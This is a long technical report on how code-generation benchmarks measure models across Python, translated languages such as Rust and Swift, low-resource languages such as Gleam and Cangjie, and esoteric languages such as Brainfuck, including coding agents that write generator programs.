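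That instruction clashes with the grading. PythonSaga uses the HumanEval format, in which the test passes the input to a function and checks its return value. In the sample problem in the paper's appendix, about dividing toys among children, the function receives the number of toys as `n`, but the description says to take it from the user. A solution that follows the description and calls Python's `input()` will wait for someone to type and will fail, even if its method is correct. One of the four printed tests is also wrong. It expects "No, it is possible" for two toys, while the reference solution returns "No, it is not possible".

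One sample can't show how many of the 185 problems have such faults. The researchers list broken syntax, half-finished code and explanations in place of code among the common errors. None of these depends on the concept being tested, but the researchers don't report how often each occurred. The 12.4% therefore reflects the combined effect of harder problems, longer stories, an awkward format and less familiar concepts, which the study can't separate.

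### Raising the difficulty alone

*MHPP* (Mostly Hard Python Problems; Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating difficulty from coverage. It keeps the form of HumanEval but has 210 new problems, 30 for each of seven sources of difficulty. GPT-4o scored 51.1% on it, compared with 91.0% on HumanEval.

| What makes the problem hard | GPT-4o, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| A short solution that takes an unusual insight | 36.3% |
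| Unstated edge cases | 45.4% |
| Many steps or constraints | 46.1% |
| Irrelevant detail in a long description | 52.9% |
| Knowledge of Python and its packages | 58.2% |
| Everyday knowledge the description leaves out | 58.8% |
| Newly defined concepts or rules | 60.1% |

Only the fifth row mainly tests knowledge of more Python, and GPT-4o did better there than on the benchmark as a whole. The other rows mostly test reasoning. One problem, which needs no Python feature beyond multiplication, describes two towns between two companies on a straight road. From the left town, *a* people walk to the left company and *b* to the right one. From the right town, *c* walk to the left company and *d* to the right one. The function has to count the encounters. Only the *b* and *c* groups walk towards each other, so the answer is `b * c`. GPT-4 returned `a * d + b * c`, which also counts people walking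 away from each other.

So a model's score can fall by about 40 points on problems that keep HumanEval's format and, for the most part, use the same Python features. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though. MHPP has 14 tests per problem, about twice as many as HumanEval, and its problems were new. A contamination detector flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems and none of the final MHPP set, so memorised answers may have helped models on the older benchmarks. The older benchmarks also have faults that lower scores. Dai and colleagues traced 18.8% of strong models' errors on MBPP to unclear descriptions, missing constraints or wrong tests.

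### Models from 2025

The models in these comparisons are old. Yadav et al. and Dai et al. tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in the knowledge-unit study is Gemma 3, from 2025. CodeEval has more recent results, for 15 models released up to July 2025. Its problems are self-contained and use only the standard library, but 38% require writing a class and many need features that HumanEval lacks. This makes it a cleaner test of coverage within Python.

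GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, came first with 90.5%. It scored 91.4% on problems that ask for a function and 89.0% on those that ask for a class, a difference within the margin of error. For a user who writes only small classes like these, a benchmark of functions would have overstated GPT-4.1's score by about two points. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 80.0%, though it scored 17% on the generated tasks and its family scored 7.2% on PythonSaga.

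CodeEval may be too lenient because it gives partial credit and its exercises are short and textbook-like. One of them asks for a generator that yields the running sum of a list, which takes five lines. GPT-4.1 scored 82.8% on the problems that Brahman and Mahoor classed as advanced.

Its scores varied by category. It got 97.5% on file formats, 95.6% on web requests and 94.6% on generators and iterators, and HumanEval has no problems in any of these areas. Error handling was lower, at 84.2%. It scored below 80% in three of the 24 categories: logging (79.4%), design patterns (78.8%) and concurrency (73.9%). The best concurrency score of any model in the comparison was 77.3%, by OpenAI's o3-mini. That category has only 22 problems, so the margin of error is about 17 points either way.

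## The same problems in other widely used languages

Every benchmark discussed so far is in Python, so a programmer who works in Java or Rust has to guess how much of a model's score carries over. Researchers can test this by translating the same problems into other languages. The difference in scores varies widely among open models from 2025: one of the best scores 26 points lower in Rust than in Python, while another scores less than a point lower. But translated problems still test what the Python originals tested, and they leave out much of what people use the other languages for.

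### Two abilities in one score

To solve a HumanEval problem, a model has to find a method, such as sorting a list and comparing neighbours, and then write it in Python. The score combines these two abilities. Skill at finding methods should carry over to other languages, because the method stays the same, but skill at writing Python may not.

*Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces PseudoEval, a benchmark that measures how well models can write a given solution in a particular programming language. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turned popular user solutions to recent LeetCode problems in Python, C++ and Rust into pseudocode, an outline of the steps that avoids explicit types and language-specific features. Ten models then wrote programs from the ordinary problem descriptions and, separately, from the pseudocode.

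| Average pass@1 of the ten models | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the description | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| From the pseudocode | 75% | 66% | 46% |

Giving the models pseudocode doubled their success rate in Python, so finding the method was the main obstacle there. In Rust, they failed more than half the time even with pseudocode. It made little difference which language the pseudocode was based on. The models wrote correct Rust 44% of the time from pseudocode based on Python solutions and 46% of the time from pseudocode based on Rust solutions.

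The gap between Python and Rust is 10 points when models start from the description and 29 points when they start from the pseudocode. It is smaller from the description because a model that can't find the method fails in every language. A score is roughly s × e, where s is the chance of finding the method and e is the chance of writing it correctly once found. If s is small, a large difference in e changes the score by only a few points. On the hardest problems, the models averaged 9% in Python and 5% in Rust from the description, but 58% and 25% from the pseudocode. A benchmark of very hard problems can therefore hide a weakness in a particular language.

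Seven of the ten models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and all ten date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The gap was already smaller for the strongest model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which reached 91% in Python and 75% in Rust from the pseudocode.

### How MultiPL-E translates a problem

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translated HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other languages, including Java, JavaScript, C++, Go and Rust. The translators don't need to convert the reference solutions, because the model writes its own solution, which the tests check. This avoids the difficult task of translating whole programs automatically, and it leaves so little to translate that each language could have its own translator, typically of about 200 lines. The shortest, for Racket, has 38 lines and the longest, for Swift, has 479.

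Each translator handles four parts of a problem:

1. **The signature.** The translator rewrites the function's name and inputs in the new syntax. For Java it also puts the function inside a class, as Java requires.
2. **The types.** Python programmers may leave out the types of inputs and results. *Statically typed* languages such as Java, C++ and Rust generally require them in a signature, and check them before the program runs. Most HumanEval problems already include types, and the researchers added the missing ones by hand. MBPP has none, so the program infers them from the values in the assertions.
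3. **The docstring.** The description becomes a comment, and simple rules replace Python's vocabulary. A "list" becomes a "vector" in Rust. In Perl, a "dictionary" becomes a "hash" and "return True" becomes "return 1", because Perl has no separate true and false values.
4. **The assertions.** The translator converts every value, including values nested inside lists, and picks an equality check that compares the contents item by item.

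Cassano and colleagues also replaced the three assertions in each MBPP prompt with a function signature, so that the model could no longer see the tests.

Small decisions in a translator's design can shift the scores. Perl functions have no named inputs, so the translator adds lines that name them. Codex scored 8 points lower without those lines. Changing the comment style lowered its score by 3.1 points in PHP and raised it by 1.9 in Racket. A difference of two or three points between languages may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model.

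Even in 2022, some languages were no harder than Python. A newer version of Codex scored 45.9% on the Python problems and about two points more on the JavaScript ones. Its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript were not reliably different from its Python score either.

### One assertion in Rust

HumanEval's problem 136 asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` in place of either one if the list has no such number. With the function's name shortened to `lsi`, one of its tests is:

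```python
assert lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
```

Under MultiPL-E's rules, the Rust signature and test look like this:

```rust
fn lsi(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>)

assert_eq!(lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
```

The list becomes a vector of `isize`, a Rust integer type, and the expected answer changes from `1` to `Some(1)`. A Python variable can hold a number and later hold `None`, but Rust has a special type, `Option`, for values that may be missing. An `Option` is either `None` or `Some` with a value inside. In a problem whose answer is always a number, the `1` would stay a plain `1`, so the translator has to check the function's return type to choose the right form.

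The new language also changes when a mistake is found. One of Codex's Python answers to this problem replaced an empty list of negative numbers with `None` and then tried to find its largest item. In Python, that code runs until it crashes during the test. Rust's compiler, which checks the code and translates it into a form the machine can run, would reject the same step before any test ran, because a variable that holds a vector can't also hold `None`.

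### Problems that don't translate

Cassano and colleagues dropped three of HumanEval's 164 problems because their prompts include a finished helper function in Python, and the translators can't convert function bodies. They replaced randomised tests with fixed ones in two others. Some statically typed languages lose up to five more problems because these use types such as `Any` (a value of any type), which has no Rust equivalent in MultiPL-E. MultiPL-E also leaves out C and SQL because their data types don't correspond closely enough to Python's. Omitting SQL is a real loss of coverage, since it accounted for 6% of the coding requests in Anthropic's 2025 data.

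Other problems were translated but no longer work. In *SwiftEval*, Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025) examined the versions in Swift, Apple's main language for apps, and found eight HumanEval problems that no model had ever solved. One requires rounding a number to the nearest integer, and its tests use Python's rule that halves go to the nearest even number. Python rounds 8.5 to 8, but Swift, JavaScript and C++ round it to 9. Another fault was an input named `operator`, a reserved word in Swift.

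About 10% of the Swift MBPP problems had serious faults involving tuples, which are fixed groups of values. One asks the model to turn a list of any length into a tuple, which is impossible because a tuple's size in Swift must be set in advance. If all eight unsolved HumanEval problems are impossible too, even a perfect model would score about 95% in Swift. A five-point gap between Python and Swift scores would then be due to the impossible problems, not the model.

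At about the same time, a team at Amazon built MBXP, a similar benchmark covering 13 languages, and described it in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022). Like Google's original MBPP, it shows the model the same assertions that later grade the answer, which Cassano and colleagues consider less reliable than hidden tests. They also criticise its use of catch-all types such as Java's `Object` where a more precise type would be natural. Language experts reviewed the quality of MBXP's generated code, according to *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023). Petrukha and colleagues found, however, that languages such as C++, Ruby and Swift often did not get the careful manual checks that Java and JavaScript received.

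### One set of tests for twelve languages

Programming contests avoid this work because they accept many languages and use the same tests for all of them. A contest program reads text from standard input and prints its answer to standard output, which practically every language supports. The judge only has to compare the printed answer with the expected one. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) used this format to extend LiveCodeBench, the collection of dated contest problems, from Python to twelve languages. In the paper's example, the assertion `binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10` would need several lines of Java. As a contest test, it is the input `5 2` and the output `10` in every language.

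LiveCodeBench takes its problems from AtCoder, Codeforces and LeetCode. The first two sites already use this format for most of their problems, but LeetCode asks for a function, so a converter rewrites its examples and hidden tests as text. It puts spaces between the items of a list and, for a two-dimensional table, gives the number of rows on the first line. The descriptions need no translation because the contest authors wrote them for people using many languages. Ivanova and colleagues checked about 500 problems by hand and found none that depended on features of one language.

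The main experiment tested 24 models on problems published between February and May 2025. Each score is the average pass@1 over ten runs, and every program was limited to six seconds and 4 GB of memory per test. The Python scores were within about three points of the published LiveCodeBench results on average, so the conversion doesn't seem to have made the problems harder.

The format does add a task, because the program also has to read and split up its input correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types added, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in problem-solving ability. It more likely comes from something minor, such as the way the model's JavaScript programs read the input. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may lower some scores.

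### Gaps within single models

The table shows results for five of the 24 models in six of the languages. The last column averages all eleven languages other than Python.

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Go | Rust | Average without Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium reasoning effort) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 67.5% |
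| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 64.6% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B | 56.0% | 37.3% | 33.1% | 8.2% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% |

Qwen3's Python score is 26.3 points higher than its Rust score, almost the same as its Java score, and slightly lower than its C++ score. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scores only 0.6 points lower in Rust than in Python, so it does much better than Qwen3 in Rust despite its lower Python score. It is weaker in C# (57.3%) and Scala (54.1%).

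Qwen3's trouble with Rust seems to be largely that it can often write a correct program but doesn't do so consistently. With five attempts per problem, it solved 83.6% of the problems in Python and 75.3% in Rust, which cuts the gap to about eight points. A higher *temperature*, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, also increased its first-attempt score in Rust from 47.7% to 54.2%, while its Python score stayed the same.

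The two Nemotron models from Nvidia have by far the largest gaps. Ivanova and colleagues describe them as models without explicit training in several languages, which exceed 60% in Python and stay below 30% elsewhere. The 30% limit holds on average, but OpenReasoning-Nemotron reaches 44.2% in C++ and 40.8% in Java. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron passed 60% in Python only at higher temperatures. Nobody could tell from a Python score of 64.4% that almost every Rust program would fail. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model, scored only 27.5% in Python but 24.7% in Rust.

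The 24 models averaged 48.2% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, and less than 29% in Scala. The shared six-second time limit is unlikely to explain Python's lead. Python programs usually run much more slowly than C++ programs, so the limit should, if anything, lower Python's score.

The problems' dates protect against contamination only if a model's training data ends before February 2025. Ivanova and colleagues list GPT-OSS's training cutoff as 5 August 2025, but that is the day OpenAI released the model, and its training data may have ended earlier. Based on that date, they can't rule out that the model had seen the problems, perhaps with solutions in several languages, so its unusually even scores deserve some caution.

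They also tested only openly available models, none newer than August 2025. The results show how far performance in other languages can fall below a model's Python score, but they are a poor guide to the size of that gap in the leading models of late 2026. GPT-OSS's results suggest that the gap can nearly disappear, at least for Rust.

### What translated problems leave out

A model could score 100% on a translated benchmark and still write poor Rust or Java, because translated problems barely test memory ownership, type systems, libraries or build tools. In their survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difficulty of moving between languages to these factors.

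*Ownership* is Rust's way of managing memory. Every value has one owner, and a function can either take a value over or borrow it for a while:

```rust
fn total(prices: Vec<isize>) -> isize    // takes the list over
fn total(prices: &[isize]) -> isize      // borrows the list
```

After a call to the first version, the caller can no longer use the list. A Rust programmer would normally choose the second version for a function that only reads the prices. MultiPL-E always uses the first, because a Python signature doesn't show when borrowing would be appropriate. The model therefore never has to decide whether the function's inputs and result should be owned or borrowed, which is one of the most common decisions in Rust.

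The fixed signature also removes most of the work of designing types. In an online shop written in Swift or Java, a programmer might define an order status that can only be "paid", "shipped" or "returned", so that the compiler rejects anything else. A function that takes a list of integers and returns an integer has no need for such a type. Multi-LCB leaves the program's structure to the model, but the input and output are plain text and the program is short, so new types would add little there either.

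The benchmarks grade only a program's results, so they don't test whether its code is *idiomatic*, meaning written the way experienced users of the language write it. Idiomatic code is easier for those users to read and change. A Java answer that imitates Python line by line passes if its output is right.

Translated exercises almost never involve build tools or libraries. Rust projects normally use Cargo, which downloads libraries and compiles the files in the right order, but a translated exercise fits in one file. Translated JavaScript exercises have no web pages, although many people write JavaScript mainly for the web. Tasks set in whole projects can test such things in several languages. Cassano and colleagues regard the mismatch between the tasks and each language's typical uses as the main threat to their results, because they used the same tasks for scripting languages and systems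 languages, which programmers use for very different purposes.

### Tasks written for each language

The alternative is to write new tasks for every language. *McEval* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for 40 languages, with about 50 code-writing tasks in each. Ten software developers wrote the problems, solutions and tests and graded each task as easy, medium or hard. At least two people worked on each sample independently, and three volunteers then checked the benchmark and corrected errors. Because the tasks don't start from Python functions, McEval can include languages that a translator would have to skip, such as C and HTML.

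McEval also tests whether a model can explain code. The model describes a program in English and then rebuilds it from its own description, and the rebuilt version must pass the usual tests. This avoids grading the English text, though a model could fail at either step.

Chai and colleagues tested 23 models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo led by a wide margin, even though several open models had matched or beaten models like them on HumanEval. Models generally did better in object-oriented languages than in functional and procedural ones, but language style may not be the cause, because functional and procedural languages also tend to have less public code to learn from.

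Petrukha and colleagues built SwiftEval after finding the faults in the translated problems, applying the same idea to Swift alone. An experienced Swift engineer wrote its 28 tasks, which include comparing software version numbers, running another program with given arguments and building a cache with a maximum size. According to MacPaw (2025), the software company where the three researchers work, these tasks require Swift keywords such as `private`, `case` and `init`, which translated Python problems never use.

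| Model | HumanEval (Python) | SwiftEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 32B | 92.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 7B | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 6.7B | 78.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 81.3% |

On HumanEval, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores almost as high as GPT-4o, but on SwiftEval it scores less than half as high. Across the 44 models, 12,518 of the 14,671 failed answers didn't compile. This suggests that the models had trouble with the language itself, though not necessarily with Swift alone. SwiftEval's tasks were also new, and some ask for whole classes or supply surrounding code. Petrukha and colleagues suspect that small models had memorised parts of HumanEval, which would also widen the gap.

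The scores are also less certain than they look, because there are only 28 tasks. The published margin for GPT-4o is ±2.6 points, which is what 560 independent answers would give. But GPT-4o answered each task 20 times, and answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If we treat the tasks as a sample of possible Swift tasks, the margin could be as wide as ±12 points.

Using separate tasks for each language also makes scores no longer comparable across languages, an objection Ivanova and colleagues raise to McEval. If a model scores 80% on the Kotlin tasks and 60% on the Go tasks, it may be worse at Go, or the Go tasks may be harder. The difficulty labels help a little, but different people may apply them differently. With 50 tasks per language, chance can also shift a score by more than ten points in either direction. McEval can still help a team choose a model for Go, because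 every model is tested on the same Go tasks. To find out whether a model is weaker in Go than in Python, the team would need the same problems in both languages.

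## Languages with little or no training data

Go and Rust are less common than Python, but models have still trained on large amounts of both. Other languages are so new, private or obscure that models have seen almost no code in them. A model that scores 97% on HumanEval in Python can score 5% in one of these. In experiments published in 2026, a short summary of the syntax, or the chance to run code, sometimes turned near-total failure into success on the same problems, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model can't program without familiar code to imitate.

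### From Python to MoonBit

Researchers call a programming language *high-resource* if a model could have learned from abundant public code in it, *low-resource* if that code is scarce, and *no-resource* if there is almost none. The thresholds are loose. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) compared nine languages, using the number of public GitHub repositories in July 2025 as a guide to these categories. Their two no-resource languages are Gleam, a functional language whose first stable version appeared in March 2024, and MoonBit, a language for cloud computing whose compiler came out in December 2024. Both stand in for the private languages that some companies develop for their own use, which outsiders can't test.

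The researchers used 154 HumanEval problems and 355 MBPP problems that exist in all nine languages. They also used 227 hard tasks from McEval, which differ from language to language, and translated them into all nine. ChatGPT drafted the Gleam and MoonBit translations, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Four models then attempted every problem ten times in every language. The table shows the scores of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

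| Language | Class | Repositories | HumanEval | MBPP | Hard McEval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | high | 21,500,000 | 96.8% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| Java | high | 18,700,000 | 92.9% | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| R | low | 981,000 | 74.5% | 66.9% | 80.1% |
| Lua | low | 517,000 | 84.0% | 67.4% | 69.1% |
| Haskell | low | 155,000 | 87.2% | 75.6% | 84.0% |
| Julia | low | 81,000 | 83.7% | 77.9% | 73.2% |
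| Racket | low | 22,200 | 79.7% | 66.6% | 52.1% |
| Gleam | none | 2,900 | 4.6% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | none | 400 | 7.3% | 15.0% | 1.1% |

o3-mini scores only 17 points lower on HumanEval in Racket than in Python, although Racket has almost a thousand times fewer repositories. Gleam has about eight times fewer repositories than Racket, and the score drops by another 75 points. The difference in training data was probably larger than eightfold, because o3-mini's data ends in October 2023 and only 560 Gleam repositories existed before March 2024. A language's class therefore also depends on the model's age, since newer models could have trained on far more Gleam code than o3-mini did.

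Among the low-resource languages, the number of repositories predicts scores poorly. The four models scored higher in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, although Lua has about half as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the models do better in Lua because it is similar to Python.

### Code that never ran

Most of the failed Gleam and MoonBit programs had syntax errors, so they never ran. Syntax errors made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in these two languages and 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In the other languages, the share was usually below 10%, though it reached about 30% in Java.

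When a program has a syntax error, the tests never run, so the result doesn't show whether the model found the right method. Longer programs are also much more likely to fail this way. If each line independently has an 80% chance of being valid, a one-line function will be valid 80% of the time, but a ten-line function only 11% of the time, even if the method is always right.

This helps to explain why the scores on MBPP are higher than those on the hard tasks. One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a cube, and this is a correct answer in MoonBit:

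```
fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int {
    return l * l * l;
}
```

The prompt contains the signature, so the model has to write only the middle line, which would look the same in Java but would fail in Gleam, which has no `return` keyword. A model can pass such a test without having learned any MoonBit. GPT-4o scored 20.3% on MBPP in Gleam and 16.5% in MoonBit, but only about 1% on the hard tasks in either language. Even a very low function-level score can overstate how well a model handles an unfamiliar language.

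### Teaching a model Gleam

Giagnorio and colleagues also tried to teach the models the two languages by adding information to the prompt or training the models further. The table shows the effect on the hard tasks for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Help given | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar functions in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Relevant documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
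| Fine-tuning on functions paired with descriptions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining on all available code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with instruction-following added | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Examples did more on easier problems. With five of them in the prompt, o3-mini's HumanEval score in MoonBit rose from 7% to 39%.

Further pretraining continues the model's original training on raw text, so it can use every file. Fine-tuning, as done here, needs functions that come with a description, which left only 3.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Gleam instead of 28.3 million. Further pretraining works best on a base model, however, so the researchers added the ability to follow instructions afterwards, with arithmetic on the models' parameters:

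new model = further-trained base + (original instruct model − original base).

The part in brackets is whatever instruction training had changed. Adding it costs almost nothing and doubled the Gleam score on the hard tasks.

With this treatment, Qwen2.5-Coder scored about as well in MoonBit as it does in Racket, where it solves 33.0% of the same tasks. The extra training used fewer than 14 million tokens of MoonBit code and documentation, and the researchers had removed files that overlapped with the benchmarks. That is far too little to teach a model programming from scratch, so the model must already have had most of the problem-solving skill but not known the language well enough to use it. It still scored far lower in MoonBit than in Python, where it solves 70.6% of these tasks.

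### A cheat sheet for Cangjie

Most programmers can't retrain a model, so methods that only change the prompt or add tools matter more to them. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for HarmonyOS apps. The 248 tasks in their benchmark, CangjieBench, are hand translations of all 164 HumanEval problems and of 84 problems from ClassEval, a benchmark that asks for a whole class with several methods.

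The researchers tested six models, each with more than 200 billion parameters. The syntax summary in the table is 2,146 tokens long and covers 20 topics, such as loops and number types. The agents could read the official documentation, run the compiler and revise their code.

| Help given | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| Documentation found by keyword search | 26.2% | 23.8% | 14.1% |
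| Example code found by keyword search | 33.9% | 23.0% | 16.5% |
| Syntax summary | 50.4% | 40.7% | 33.9% |
| Agent | 66.9% | 31.9% | 21.4% |

Of the failures without help, 84% contained syntax from other languages, such as Python's `for i in range(n)`. Searches often returned the wrong material. For a task that involved cutting up a string, one search returned documentation about lists, and the model then called a `substring` function that Cangjie doesn't have. The short summary worked better because it covered the basic rules that every program needs.

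When GPT-5 received a correct Python solution to translate in addition to the syntax summary, its score on the HumanEval problems fell from 64.0% to 44.5%. Fewer of its programs compiled because it copied Python habits into Cangjie.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the algorithms and fail only at the syntax. This fits the results on the HumanEval problems well, but not those on the class problems. When GPT-5 worked as an agent, 67.9% of its classes compiled but only 32.1% passed the tests, so many of the failures were valid Cangjie that did the wrong thing. When it was also given the Python class, 58.3% passed, although slightly fewer compiled. The Python code may simply have settled details that the descriptions left open, but unfamiliar syntax still doesn't explain why classes that compiled failed the tests.

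The GPT-5 agent also used a lot of tokens, about 392,000 per HumanEval problem. Ten separate answers written with the syntax summary used about 46,000. They scored 96.3% at pass@10, compared with the agent's 84.8% at pass@1, but pass@10 is useful only to someone who has the tests. The agents worked without the summary, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would do with it.

### Problems that are easy in Python

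Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie are all meant to be convenient to use. *Esoteric languages* are not. People invent them as jokes, puzzles or demonstrations, and almost nobody uses them for work. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose five of them:

- **Brainfuck** has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
- **Befunge-98** places its commands on a two-dimensional grid, and the program can run through them in any of four directions.
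- **Whitespace** uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Unlambda** builds every program by combining a few basic functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs look like plays, and the characters' lines carry out the calculations.

In Brainfuck, adding the second cell to the first looks like this:

```
>[-<+>]<
```

The program moves one cell to the right, then repeatedly subtracts one from that cell and adds one to the cell on its left until the right-hand cell reaches zero. Adding two numbers that a user types takes much more code, because "12" arrives as two separate characters and a cell can't hold a value above 255.

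The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The top models solved all of them in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2% with any of five prompting methods, and none solved any problem outside the easiest quarter. The prompts included documentation for the language, and adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

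The best result, 11.2% in Befunge-98, came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when it could revise each program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. (An interpreter is the program that runs the code.)

### The same problems with files and an interpreter

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the problems, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and could keep files from one problem to the next. It could run its code any number of times and had three chances to submit a solution to hidden tests. After each submission, it saw how many tests had passed, but not the tests themselves.

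GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems across the four languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The other agents averaged between 11.3% and 66.3%. Results from two more sessions for each agent and language differed by at most two problems out of 80.

The original experiment also included GPT-5.4. The table compares its best result across the five prompting methods in that experiment with its result as an agent.

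| Language | Best prompting method | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often avoided writing the language themselves. They wrote Python programs whose output was Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, an approach called *metaprogramming*. A simplified Python function for the addition above could look like this:

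```python
def add(source, target):
    go(source); emit("[-")
    go(target); emit("+")
    go(source); emit("]")
```

Here `emit` writes Brainfuck symbols, and `go` calculates how many steps to move left or right. The agent can name memory cells and reuse `add` in later problems, so it no longer has to count arrows. Opus adopted this approach on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers, after its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. Its Python generator produced a program of 24,500 characters that passed.

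When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. Whether the generators were written in Python mattered much less. With JavaScript generators, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust generators, they solved 55 and 79.

The drop under the prohibition may overstate the importance of generators, because the agents also lost access to the command line. The paper's main text describes everything else as unchanged, but an appendix lists this restriction. Some of the drop could come from losing other uses of the command line, such as scripts for testing.

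The evidence on Whitespace is contradictory. Sharma and colleagues write on their project page that the agents solved Whitespace and Shakespeare without generators and that the prohibition barely affected them. But according to the paper's appendix, Opus built an 84-line generator for Whitespace before its first problem, because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt a file of invisible characters.

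### Missing knowledge, ability or tools

A low score in an unfamiliar language can mean that a model can't solve the problems, that it doesn't know the language, or that it has no good way to build and test its code. Researchers can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. If the model solves the same problems in Python, it can work out the algorithms they require. If its score then rises when it is given a description of the language, it lacked knowledge of the language. If its score rises when it is given access to files and an interpreter, it lacked tools.

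By this reasoning, GPT-5's 4.8% score in Cangjie largely reflected a lack of knowledge, since a short syntax summary raised it to 50.4%. The problems in the esoteric languages were easy in Python and the prompts already contained documentation, so GPT-5.4 failed there mainly because it lacked a suitable working environment. Five rounds of interpreter feedback weren't enough, but the agent could also run Python, save helper code and test as often as it needed. It solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems even with generators prohibited, up from 6.2% with the best prompting method.

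Tools helped some of the other models very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same commands available but solved only 5% of the problems in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues tried to help three weaker agents, first with written advice to build a generator and then with a library of working helper functions that contained no solutions to the problems.

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
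|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use a generator library but couldn't build one from advice alone. Haiku couldn't use the library even when it was provided. It lacked the ability to combine unfamiliar parts into a working program, which is different from the ability to solve the problem in Python. A single Brainfuck score would make Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini look almost the same.

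A high score also has to be read with care. GPT-5.4's 98.8% shows that it can produce working Brainfuck, but not that it can write or edit Brainfuck directly. For a company with a private language, this could matter a great deal, because its programmers have to maintain the result. Few people would want to correct 24,500 characters of generated code by hand. (Private libraries raise a similar problem of missing knowledge, even when the language is familiar.)

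### Rare or just difficult?

Brainfuck is rare, but it would be difficult even if it were widely used, because a programmer who knows all eight commands still has to keep track of every memory cell. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their benchmark is hard by design, and they call the exotic syntax a more important cause than the lack of training data. Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain the drop from 100% to 11%.

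They reply that models have solved olympiad mathematics problems and do well in moderately common languages such as Rust, so difficulty alone shouldn't push scores this low. That reply isn't strong, because skill at mathematical proofs is little evidence of skill at the bookkeeping Brainfuck demands, and Rust, unlike Brainfuck, was designed to be practical.

The agents' results are also evidence against rarity as the main explanation. On GitHub, 2,028 repositories are labeled Brainfuck and only 125 Whitespace, but all six agents scored higher in Whitespace. Without tools, models solved a few Brainfuck problems and no Whitespace ones, and their Whitespace code mostly failed before it could run. Rarity may therefore explain much of the trouble with syntax, while the language's design determines how much work remains once the syntax is right.

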